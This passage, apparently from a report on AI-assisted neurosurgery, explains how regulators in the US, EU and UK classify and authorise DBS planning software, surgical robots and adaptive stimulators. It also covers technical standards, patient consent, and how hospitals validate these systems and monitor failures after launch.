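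Much of the disagreement over blame is about whether the surgeon could realistically have caught the error. It seems fair to blame a surgeon who accepted a target that was visibly outside the nucleus, but much less fair if a robot burned the tissue before anyone could react. The EU's legal duty of human oversight does not change how fast people can react. But surgeons who expect the manufacturer to pay may check less carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

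### What patients should know

Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to tell patients what the AI does, how the surgeon can check and override it, what experience the surgeon has with it, and what the alternatives are, including surgery without it. The discussion should also cover malfunctions, privacy and the chance that the system works less well for patients like them. They also argue that if hospitals introduced certificates for particular AI tools, a surgeon who lacked one and did not tell the patient could breach informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard.

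Jazini, a surgeon interviewed by JMIR, already has a long discussion with patients before robotic operations and shows them examples. This makes sense when a machine moves an instrument, but less so for every program that sharpens a scan, because a patient who hears about ten pieces of software may miss the one that matters. A reasonable test for what to discuss is whether it could change the patient's decision.

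At home, patients with adaptive DBS are the only people who can notice a problem. So before they leave the clinic, they should know which changes in speech, walking or mood to report, and should have practised switching back to constant stimulation themselves.

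## Meeting the regulatory requirements

A manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission before it can sell one of these systems to a hospital. The evidence it must supply depends mainly on the intended use, which is what the manufacturer says the device is for in its labelling, instructions and advertising. Suppose three companies license the same network for outlining the subthalamic nucleus (STN). One sells it for viewing scans, another for proposing DBS targets, and a third for steering a robot to the target. A wrong outline could do far more harm in the robot than in the viewer, so the robot's maker will need more evidence.

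### Classifying three examples

The US sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Class I devices have to meet only general controls, such as registration and honest labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices normally need full approval.

| | Target-planning software | Robot that acts on images | Adaptive stimulator |
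| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | OptimMRI | Maestro with ScoPilot | Percept |
| Intended use | Help a surgeon find a target on an MRI | Hold instruments and keep the camera on a chosen one | Treat Parkinson's disease with a current that follows a brain signal |
| US class | II | II | III |
| US route | 510(k) | 510(k) | PMA |

Of the three devices, only the stimulator is in the highest risk class, although its adaptive rule uses no machine learning. The class depends on how much harm a device could do, and the stimulator sends current into the brain for years.

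Maestro is a Class II device, like software that marks a scan. It moves by itself, but only to aim a camera. Agler warns that a Class II device may need premarket approval (PMA) once its maker adds autonomy. For example, if ScoPilot also cut tissue, Moon Surgical would probably find no similar device on the market to compare it with.

### What each US route asks for

In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on sale. According to UCLA's *Pre Submission Meeting Briefing Package Template* (2025), the review compares the two devices' indications for use, their technology and, where applicable, their test results. The technology may differ only if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and tests show the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Tests of planning software often compare its output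 with experts' outlines, as they did for the SIS System and OptimMRI. FDA can ask for clinical data but often does not.

US law puts a new type of device in Class III by default because it has no predicate. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer argue that the risk is only moderate and that special controls can manage it. If FDA agrees, it writes those controls into an order. Makers of similar devices can then use the 510(k) route, but they must meet the same controls.

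The controls can differ a lot between devices. The order for TESSA, the knee surgery overlay described earlier, requires tests in a realistic model but no trial in patients. For MIRA, a surgical robot, FDA required clinical data from patients like those the robot will treat, according to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*. The data must include how often surgeons had to convert to open surgery, and the rate, severity and cause of device-related harm. The MIRA order also requires animal tests.

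For a PMA, the manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial, rather than rely on a predicate. FDA must also approve later changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Medtronic already had approval for constant DBS, so it applied for adaptive DBS as a change to an approved device. Even a PMA does not guarantee a blinded comparison with the older treatment, since patients in ADAPT-PD knew when they had moved to adaptive stimulation.

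The humanitarian device exemption covers devices for rare conditions, meaning fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. The maker has to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. DBS for dystonia reached US patients this way.

A company unsure which route applies can ask FDA before submitting anything. Agler gives 70 days as the usual time for written feedback.

### Why planning software is not exempt as decision support

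Some software that advises doctors is not a medical device under US law, so FDA does not review it. Agler lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire or process medical images or physiological signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

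Target-planning software fails the first condition because it processes an MRI, even though the surgeon can inspect the coordinates for as long as necessary and reject them. A program that finds the borders of the STN from microelectrode recordings also fails, because the recordings are physiological signals. But a program that used a patient's age, symptoms and medication to suggest whether to consider DBS might qualify if it showed the basis for its suggestion and the decision was not urgent.

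FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, presents the update as reassuring for software companies. But Congress wrote the condition about images into the law, so FDA cannot remove it by revising guidance. The condition is blunt, but there is a case for it, because a doctor can check a rule about age or medication by reading it but cannot follow how a network turned millions of voxels into a single point.

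### How much force each FDA document has

Statutes, regulations and the special controls in a De Novo order are binding. Final guidance is FDA's advice on how to satisfy the law, and a manufacturer can use another method if it works as well. Draft guidance shows what FDA is likely to recommend, but it is not yet in effect. FDA publishes discussion papers only to gather opinions.

| Subject | Document | Force |
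| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-loop control | Draft 2021, final guidance 2023 | Advice |
| Change control plans | Statute 2022, final guidance 2024 | Optional, but an authorised plan sets limits the maker must keep to |
| AI device lifecycles | Draft guidance, January 2025 | Not in effect |
| Human factors | Final guidance on methods 2016, draft on what to submit 2022 | The final guidance is advice |
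| Cybersecurity | Statute 2022, with final guidance | The statute is binding for connected devices |
| Surgical robots | Draft guidance, September 2026 | Not in effect |
| Generative AI | Discussion paper, August 2026 | None |

**Closed-loop control.** FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices With Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2021) announced draft guidance for devices that adjust treatment automatically in response to a body signal. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the draft covered the sensor's accuracy and speed, and how its readings change across its range or because of artefacts. It also covered the part that delivers the treatment, the user interface, and testing from the laboratory to patients.

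The point about artefacts applies to DBS. In the Berlin study, walking produced an artefact that raised one patient's current. A test with the patient sitting still in a clinic could have missed it.

**Change control plans.** A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward if the company wants to retrain a network every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review the changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will make and test it, and how it could affect patients. It can then make the changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Moon Surgical has such a plan for ScoPilot.

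The protection depends on the pass mark. Suppose a company plans to retrain its STN software and release a new version only if at least 95% of predicted centres are within 2 mm. A version that scores 96% overall would pass, even if it scored only 80% on one brand of scanner. A better plan would also set a minimum for each brand of scanner.

**AI device lifecycles.** Under the January 2025 draft, an application for an AI device should include where the training and test data came from, how the model works, how well it performs in different patient groups and how the company will monitor it after release. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the draft had received 48 submissions when comments closed in April 2025. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only the more advanced kinds.

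For fiscal 2026, the final version was on FDA's list of documents to finish if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October.

**Human factors.** Manufacturers should test a device with typical users on any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people per user group, which is enough to find a confusing button but not to measure automation bias. If one surgeon in ten would accept an obviously wrong target, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 would do so in a single trial each. The draft guidance on what to submit dates from December 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA device guidance agenda*, and was on the same "if resources allow" list for fiscal 2026.

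**Cybersecurity.** For devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, US law requires the manufacturer to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, to be able to supply updates, and to give FDA a list of each device's software components. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the lists show which devices contain it.

### The draft on surgical robots

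The FDA appears to have had no formal guidance on surgical robots until September 2026, when it issued a 50-page draft. The draft's subjects include system stability and delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, wireless links, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). According to Medmarc, the draft applies to software-controlled robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises.

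FDA's draft excludes autonomous robots, robotic catheters and remote operation, though FDA notes that some of the advice may be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems. Operation counts as "remote" if the surgeon's console is outside the operating room, even if it is in the next room. The draft excludes the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding because they are meant to be autonomous, and at least two of them are also excluded because they drive or steer catheters.

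It is less clear how FDA would classify some robots already on sale. ScoPilot, for example, moves the camera arm by itself, but under a surgeon's supervision. The draft applies if FDA counts this as supervised operation, but if FDA counts it as autonomy, only the relevant parts of the draft's advice apply.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and make the draft consistent with other FDA guidance. They also raised questions about animal testing and how to evaluate simulations. The request for consistency is reasonable, since different lists of security tests in two documents would add work without making robots safer. But FDA could remove only requirements that go beyond the statute, which makes monitoring flaws and supplying updates mandatory.

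On 2 and 3 December, FDA held a public workshop on the robots it had left out. The agenda included terminology, technical questions, benefits and risks, and possible future policy. According to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. The workshop did not change any requirements, so makers of autonomous robots still have to agree with FDA case by case on what evidence to provide.

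A banner on the web page for FDA's workshop *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) explains that federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under Executive Order 14434. Both terms may appear during the transition, so searches for these documents should include both. The new term does not indicate what a device can do.

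### Generative AI and the two risk axes

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, often in response to open-ended requests. It is hard to test because the same question can get different answers and the underlying model may change. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper FDA published in August 2026, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change of policy. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

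FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity. The surgical examples in the table are invented.

| Activity | Low consequence if wrong | High consequence if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-directive | Names the instrument in view | Names the duct in view |
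| Directs an action | Suggests cleaning the camera | Tells the surgeon which duct to clip |
| Acts under supervision | Adjusts the lights while the surgeon watches | Places a clip while the surgeon watches |
| Fully autonomous | Files the video after the operation | Clips and cuts by itself |

Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which are usually used to assess risk. The comparison only partly holds. A given error is more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision, but a more independent system may also make fewer errors, so the level of activity alone does not determine the probability of harm.

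A product can also move along the activity axis during use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually become more directive. A surgeon might first ask an assistant to name a structure and then ask whether it is safe to cut. The manufacturer would have to test the assistant for the second question even if it meant the assistant to answer only the first.

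FDA is considering modelling its evidence requirements on how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, and the company would then confirm the results with clinical data. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output. This would suit surgical video well, because researchers could later compare the output with what the surgeon found, but it would not show how surgeons behave once they can see the output.

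FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. Lenz points out that FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. This trade seems more defensible for software that gives advice than for a robot that cuts, because monitoring finds errors only after they have happened.

Another problem is that a device may rely on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can change at any time. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to refer to in their applications. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product.

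Critics mostly accept the axes but want to know their regulatory consequences. Covington notes that FDA has not said how the grid relates to Classes I to III or how much evidence each part of it would require. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that the grid should not become a de facto new classification system. The Chamber also fears that sharp borders would lead companies to base their designs on the categories instead of the risks.

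The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the test should be whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and any clinical decision, considering factors such as how urgent the situation is, whether a person reviews the output and how qualified that person is. The test is fair, but software for patients with an implanted stimulator could easily fail it. A patient at home might change a setting on a chatbot's advice before any clinician had seen that advice.

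### Reporting harm after sale

US manufacturers must report to FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report, within the same period, any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Because the standard is "may have", a report is not an admission of fault.

Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so if a surgeon notices that the navigation display is 3 mm off and stops using it, the hospital may never report the error. This is one reason the number of reports about a system such as TruDi is a poor measure of how often it malfunctions.

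In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious deterioration or an operation, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. A badly chosen DBS target can mean a second operation, and an electrode path through a blood vessel can kill the patient. Planning software is therefore likely to be in class IIb or III, a stricter classification than it has in the US.

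A robot's class depends on what it does to tissue. One that cuts with electric current is likely to be in class IIb, because the energy it delivers is potentially hazardous. Implanted stimulators are in class III. So are treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems, the MDR's own example. A robot that decided where to cut from its own images might also fall under that rule.

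The EU has no equivalent of FDA for devices. For most devices above class I, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the device's technical documents. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device.

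Every manufacturer has to assess the clinical evidence for its device and keep the assessment up to date after the device goes on sale. The evidence can sometimes come from an equivalent device, but makers of implants and class III devices normally have to run their own clinical study. An EU certificate and a US approval may be based on different studies. Newronika, for example, announced the CE mark for its latest adaptive stimulator before the first participant in its pivotal US trial had received an implant.

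The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body. The manufacturer must then do the following:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep technical documents and build in automatic logs
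- explain the system's accuracy and limits to users
- make the system accurate, robust and secure
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively

Under the oversight requirement, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

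A closed-loop stimulator counts as AI under the AI Act only if it infers how to produce its output. The definition is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The Percept compares beta power with thresholds set by a clinician, so it probably falls outside the Act, even though it is in the highest class under the MDR. A stimulator that learned its own rule from the patient's data would fall under both regulations.

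Under the original Act, the high-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets 2 August 2028 as the latest date for these products. The amendment mainly changes when the duties begin, and it does not postpone anything in the MDR.

A separate December 2025 proposal on the device rules would take medical devices out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law, so manufacturers would not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. The proposal would also end the five-year limit on certificates. Manufacturers cannot rely on either change unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Both institutions can amend the proposal, so manufacturers should check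 the final text.

Manufacturers with devices already on sale under certificates from the older EU directives have until the end of 2027 to move class III devices and most class IIb implants to the MDR, and until the end of 2028 to move lower-risk devices, if they meet certain conditions. Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to use parts of EUDAMED, the EU's device database. The database should eventually make it easier for hospitals to check which certificate a product has.

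### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which Parliament has amended several times. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Approved bodies do the work of notified bodies, and the UKCA mark is the British equivalent of the CE mark. Under the current rules, manufacturers can also sell many CE-marked devices there until 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law the device was certified under. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

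The older rules can put software in a lower class than the MDR does, and the MHRA plans to raise some of these classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, so AI devices mainly have to meet the ordinary device rules and data protection law.

### What the technical standards require

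Standards are voluntary, but US and European regulators accept compliance with recognised ones as evidence that a device meets the matching legal requirement. Four standards matter most here.

| Standard | Subject | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 14971 | Managing risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining software | How accurate the software must be |
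| IEC 60601-1-10 | Closed-loop control of a body function | Which signal to use and how tightly to control it |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Electrical and mechanical safety of surgical robots | Whether the robot's choice of action is medically right |

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures such as an automatic stop, and rely on warnings only after that. For example, if its software sometimes outlined the wrong structure, the manufacturer could not simply add a line to the manual telling surgeons to check. The manufacturer must also update the risk analysis with information from real use.

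IEC 62304 covers how a company plans, writes, tests and maintains software. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, sorts software into three safety classes: class C if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if it could lead to lesser injury, and class A if no injury is possible. Higher classes need more detailed design and testing. The company also has to track every version, investigate problems and manage the risks of third-party components. The standard predates modern neural networks and sets no rules for training data, so a company could comply fully and still train a model on badly labelled scans.

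IEC 60601-1-10 covers equipment that measures a body function and adjusts treatment to control it, such as a ventilator that responds to the oxygen in a patient's blood. The manufacturer has to describe how the controller responds, including how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle. The manufacturer must also consider how patients differ, what happens if the signal is lost, and how the device falls back to a safe mode. These requirements also suit adaptive DBS, where the current can oscillate or stick at a limit. But the IEC 60601 series does not apply to the implanted parts, which are covered by ISO 14708. IEC 60601-1-10 is therefore a useful model for the implant rather than a formal requirement.

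IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotic surgical equipment. The manufacturer must control hazards such as unintended movement, collisions and loss of power, and the robot must stay safe if a single part fails. A robot that meets the standard could still clip the wrong duct, because the standard does not cover whether software has recognised the anatomy correctly.

### Are the rules too weak or too slow?

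The main objection to the 510(k) route is that similarity to an older device does not show that either device helps patients. Small losses of accuracy can also add up. For example, if FDA accepted each new planning program whose error was no more than 0.3 mm larger than its predicate's (an invented threshold), the error could grow by 1.5 mm over five generations without any program failing the comparison. The route does not require newer programs to be more accurate, although in practice they often are.

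The clinical evidence is often thin as well. In the review by Lee and colleagues described earlier, only 19 of the 49 cleared surgical robots had clinical test data. In a 2026 citizen petition, *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675*, Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety asks FDA to withdraw its December 2025 clearance of the da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, an operation that removes breast tissue but keeps the nipple. The group first wants long-term data on whether cancer returns more often. Neither a comparison of how two robots handle instruments nor a short study of complications can provide that data.

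Large trials are sometimes impossible. Showing that software halves bile duct injuries would take about 16,000 patients in each group, which few companies could afford. Requiring such trials before sale would keep good products out of hospitals along with bad ones. But that is no reason not to collect the data later. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 alone. If hospitals recorded outcomes and software versions in a common register, even rare injuries would show up within a few years. The FDA can already require follow-up studies for some devices, and could do so more often.

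The rules are also slow to appear. FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) set out questions about surgical robots for a public workshop, and the draft guidance followed 11 years later. AI has taken a similar course, which Covington traces from a discussion paper in 2019 to an action plan in 2021 and guidance some years later. Covington thinks formal guidance on generative AI could also be several steps away.

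FDA is slow to issue guidance, but in the meantime it makes policy through its reviews of individual devices. For example, it authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had written them into law. This approach has an advantage, because a rule written too early might have defined autonomy in a way that the next generation of robots made useless. However, only the applicant sees the full discussion with FDA. Competitors, surgeons and patients get a short summary, which may leave out what they most need to know. Maestro's summary, for instance, gives no figures for the system's delay or emergency stop.

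The delay matters most for autonomous robots, because the ARPA-H teams are due to reach their final milestone by about 2031. If FDA again took 11 years to get from a workshop to a draft, the draft would appear in 2037.

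## Introducing and monitoring a system in a hospital

Authorisation means that a regulator accepted the manufacturer's evidence. The hospital still has to check whether the system works with its own scanners, patients and staff. There is little research on how to do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of clinical AI in general, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire these systems.

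### Five stages and who approves each one

Most of the published advice comes from radiology. The most useful document for a surgical team is probably the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which the American College of Radiology's council approved in 2026 (American College of Radiology, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). The parameter fits target-planning software well but has nothing specific on robot arms or implants. Under it, a governance group of doctors, physicists, IT staff and others decides whether to adopt a system, and any member who requested the system does not take part in the decision.

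The parameter assigns duties to each profession but does not name a single approver for each stage. The table shows one workable division of these responsibilities for DBS planning software.

| Stage | What the hospital needs to see before moving on | Who approves the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match to the approved use | Scanners, scan settings, patients and linked equipment fall within the manufacturer's instructions | Lead DBS surgeon |
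| Connection | Complete test scans arrive on time and the right way round, and the team has rehearsed an outage | Head of imaging IT |
| Past cases | Errors stay within limits set beforehand, on every scanner | Medical physicist |
| Silent run | The same is true for new patients, with few failed or late results | Chair of the governance group |
| Supervised use | Staff can use, correct and abandon the system, and no large error remains unexplained | The chair, advised by a surgeon from outside the project |

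The team tests the software on scans of patients who have already had surgery, comparing the proposed targets with the surgeon's plan and, more usefully, with the electrode contact that worked. *ESR Essentials*, which gives European advice on imaging AI, recommends local tests even for CE-marked products, on data that the developer did not use. The sample should include poor scans and unusual brains. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests, for example with severe metal artefacts. The team should set the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, a hospital that has just spent a lot of money on the system may be tempted to accept a mean error of 2.3 mm when it had hoped for 1.5 mm.

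In a silent trial, the software processes each new patient's scan, but nobody treating the patient sees the output. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC (the chance that it scores a random infant with an obstruction above one without) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. A hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't refine the model as those researchers did, so it can only change the images it sends, restrict the use or go back to the manufacturer.

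*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials. The leader of the wider project wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. That seems reasonable for planning software, since the surgeon's own target and the final lead position provide a comparison for every patient. For an adaptive stimulator, the home recordings described earlier serve much the same purpose. A robot arm can't be tested in a silent trial, so its team has to rehearse on a phantom.

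During supervised use, two or three named surgeons plan each case by hand before they open the software's plan, and every patient has a scan that shows where the lead went. The surgeons also practice on the system's known errors during this period.

### Where the connections fail

Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a standard format in which each image has a header with the patient's name, the scan settings and the orientation. One CT examination can contain many series, and software usually uses the headers to pick the one it needs. *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* and *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, both warn that headers are often incomplete. A planning program could therefore receive a thick-slice version of the right scan, or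 only one of the two MRI series it needs. It is safer for the program to refuse an incomplete set and explain why than to carry on. At the hospital described in *State of the AI*, staff begin each rollout by checking that the right series arrive and that processing is fast enough, before radiologists test the results.

*Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data* points out that left-right errors are harder to notice because the two halves of the brain look alike. According to *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI*, these errors are very unlikely while images stay in DICOM but persist in NIfTI, another common format. The x coordinate increases towards the patient's left in DICOM and towards the right in NIfTI, so a target 12 mm to the left of the midline is at +12 in DICOM and −12 in NIfTI. If a program does not convert the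 sign, it puts the target 24 mm away, on the wrong side of the brain.

If the patient is getting a lead on each side, a left-right swap is easy to miss because each nucleus still has a target in or near it. The team can test for a swap by scanning a phantom with a marker on its right side and sending the images through every program in the chain.

Plans can also move inside the navigation software. In 2023, Medtronic recalled two versions of its StealthStation S8 software because changing the reference scan could shift the surgical plan, and switching back to the original scan did not restore it. FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* lists 2,109 affected devices in the US and no reported injuries. According to FDA, Surgical Theater separately recalled software that applied rotations inconsistently when it combined scans, and told users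 to verify the alignment in every case. Comparing the coordinates with the original plan, as described earlier, would catch a shifted plan.

A fast calculation doesn't guarantee a fast result. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends that hospitals measure the whole process, including data transfer, failed quality checks and human review. In the radiology system in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, results took 2.8 minutes on average, and 94.9% arrived in less than five minutes. This would be quick enough for a plan made the day before surgery. If the scan were done in the operating room, about one patient in 20 would lie under anaesthetic for five minutes or more while the team waited for the result.

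Faults caused by mismatched versions often appear when someone updates a connected product, such as the scanner or the image archive. The hospital needs a list of the versions it has tested together, and should rerun a few past cases whenever any of those versions changes.

An outage plan has to cover the restart as well as the failure. ROSA One is a robot arm that positions instruments for brain surgery. If it shut down after registration and the user then chose a particular menu option and recalibrated it, the arm moved to the wrong trajectory. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021) reports three complaints and an inaccurately placed electrode. Until new software was ready, hospitals had to rely on a laminated warning label attached to the robot. Brainlab also told users of its spine navigation software to recheck the orientation of the views after a crash (FDA,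 2019). After any restart, the team should repeat the landmark checks before moving an instrument.

The team also needs a way to finish the operation without the robot. In *Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery*, surgeons abandoned the robot arm in nine cases and used a navigated drill guide instead. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* reports that seven staff at a Brazilian hospital had dealt with emergency removal of robotic instruments. Four of them blamed power failures, overheating or an unresponsive robot. A DBS team that switches to a robot should therefore keep its stereotactic frame and stay practised in using it.

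### Operating time, learning curves and abandoned use

New equipment often makes operations longer. *Robotic arm vs. stereotactic frame in deep brain stimulation surgery* compared 30 patients who had robotic surgery with 47 who had frame-based surgery. Operations took 3.8 hours on average with the robot and 3.2 hours with the frame, and the radial error was 1.01 mm with the robot and 1.32 mm with the frame. Based on the meta-analysis described earlier, patients would probably not notice a gain of 0.3 mm at this level of accuracy. The robot may also remove a chance for human error, because *Robot-Assisted Deep Brain Stimulation* (2022) points out that nobody has to check and switch coordinates by hand. In that series the operation took 238 minutes, of which only 116 were between the first incision and the last stitch, so a hospital that plans its schedule from skin-to-skin times would book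 the room for about half as long as it needs.

Hines, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curves during Implementation of Robotic Stereotactic Surgery*, analysed 188 robotic DBS operations by two surgeons. The learning phase lasted 20 cases, and what they call mastery began at case 132. Both figures are based on operating time, not accuracy, and the plateau in operating time coincided with a change in where the surgeons operated. Shlobin, Huang and Wu (2022), in *Learning curves in robotic neurosurgery*, found that other teams' learning curves ranged from 3 to 75 cases. Operating time fell with experience in eight of 14 studies, but accuracy improved in only four of nine.

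Surgeons differ too. In *Short learning curve associated with robotic total knee arthroplasty*, two of five surgeons never reached a steady operating time. A hospital therefore shouldn't declare a surgeon competent after a fixed number of cases.

Practice can also improve results without any new technology. In *Determinants of accuracy in frame-based stereoelectroencephalography*, the share of potentially relevant errors fell from 32% in the first 30 operations to 20% in the next 29. If the hospital had introduced a robot between the two periods, the improvement would probably have been attributed to the robot.

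Few studies report how often teams give up on a system. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* reports that a British spine programme gave up on its system in two of 39 documented cases (5.1%, confidence interval 1.4% to 16.9%). In *How Does a Robotic Lung Resection Programme Evolve?*, surgeons switched to another method in 22% of operations, both early and late in the programme. One of the two main surgeons switched in 35 of 99 operations, far more often than the other. A high rate is not necessarily bad, since 87% of these switches were elective and a surgeon who never switches may be persisting too long.

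### What 60 cases without a failure can show

Suppose that a hospital has used a system in 60 patients without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the 3/n shortcut. For 60 cases it gives an upper limit of 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). A system that seriously harmed one patient in 20 would have a 4.6% chance of seriously harming no one in 60 cases. The University of York uses a stricter convention, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives a limit of 6%.

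| Cases with no serious failure | Highest compatible rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 5% is not very reassuring for DBS, where bleeding inside the skull occurs in only about 1% of cases. But reaching 300 cases would take about ten years at the rate in *Globus ExcelciusGPS New Cranial Robotic System for Epilepsy Surgery*, which reports 59 epilepsy operations in one hospital's first two years with its robot. Counting leads instead of patients doesn't solve the problem, because one bad registration can displace both of a patient's leads.

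A hospital might test the system on 300 old scans in a few days. If none of them produced a badly wrong target, the rate of such errors on similar scans would probably be below 1%. But this test can't detect poor registration to the patient's head, a fault in the robot arm, or a surgeon who accepts a wrong target.

Registries that pool results from many hospitals provide more live cases. If 20 hospitals each treated 15 patients a year, they would reach 300 in one year. The American College of Radiology runs a registry of this kind, Assess-AI, for imaging AI. However, a pooled rate can hide a local fault, so each hospital still has to look at its own results. If four of one hospital's 15 patients had misplaced leads because of its scan settings, and the other 285 patients had none, the pooled rate would be only 1.3%.

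### What to monitor after launch

After each operation, the team should record the difference between the planned and achieved positions along all three axes, so that it can detect a systematic shift like the one described earlier. It should scan patients at the same interval after surgery, because early scans can mislead, as they did in *Deep brain stimulation intraoperative imaging false errors*. If the errors are all in the same direction, the team could correct for them during planning, as Rajendran and colleagues suggest. But it should first check for a bent frame or a wrong setting, because the correction would cause errors once someone repaired the fault.

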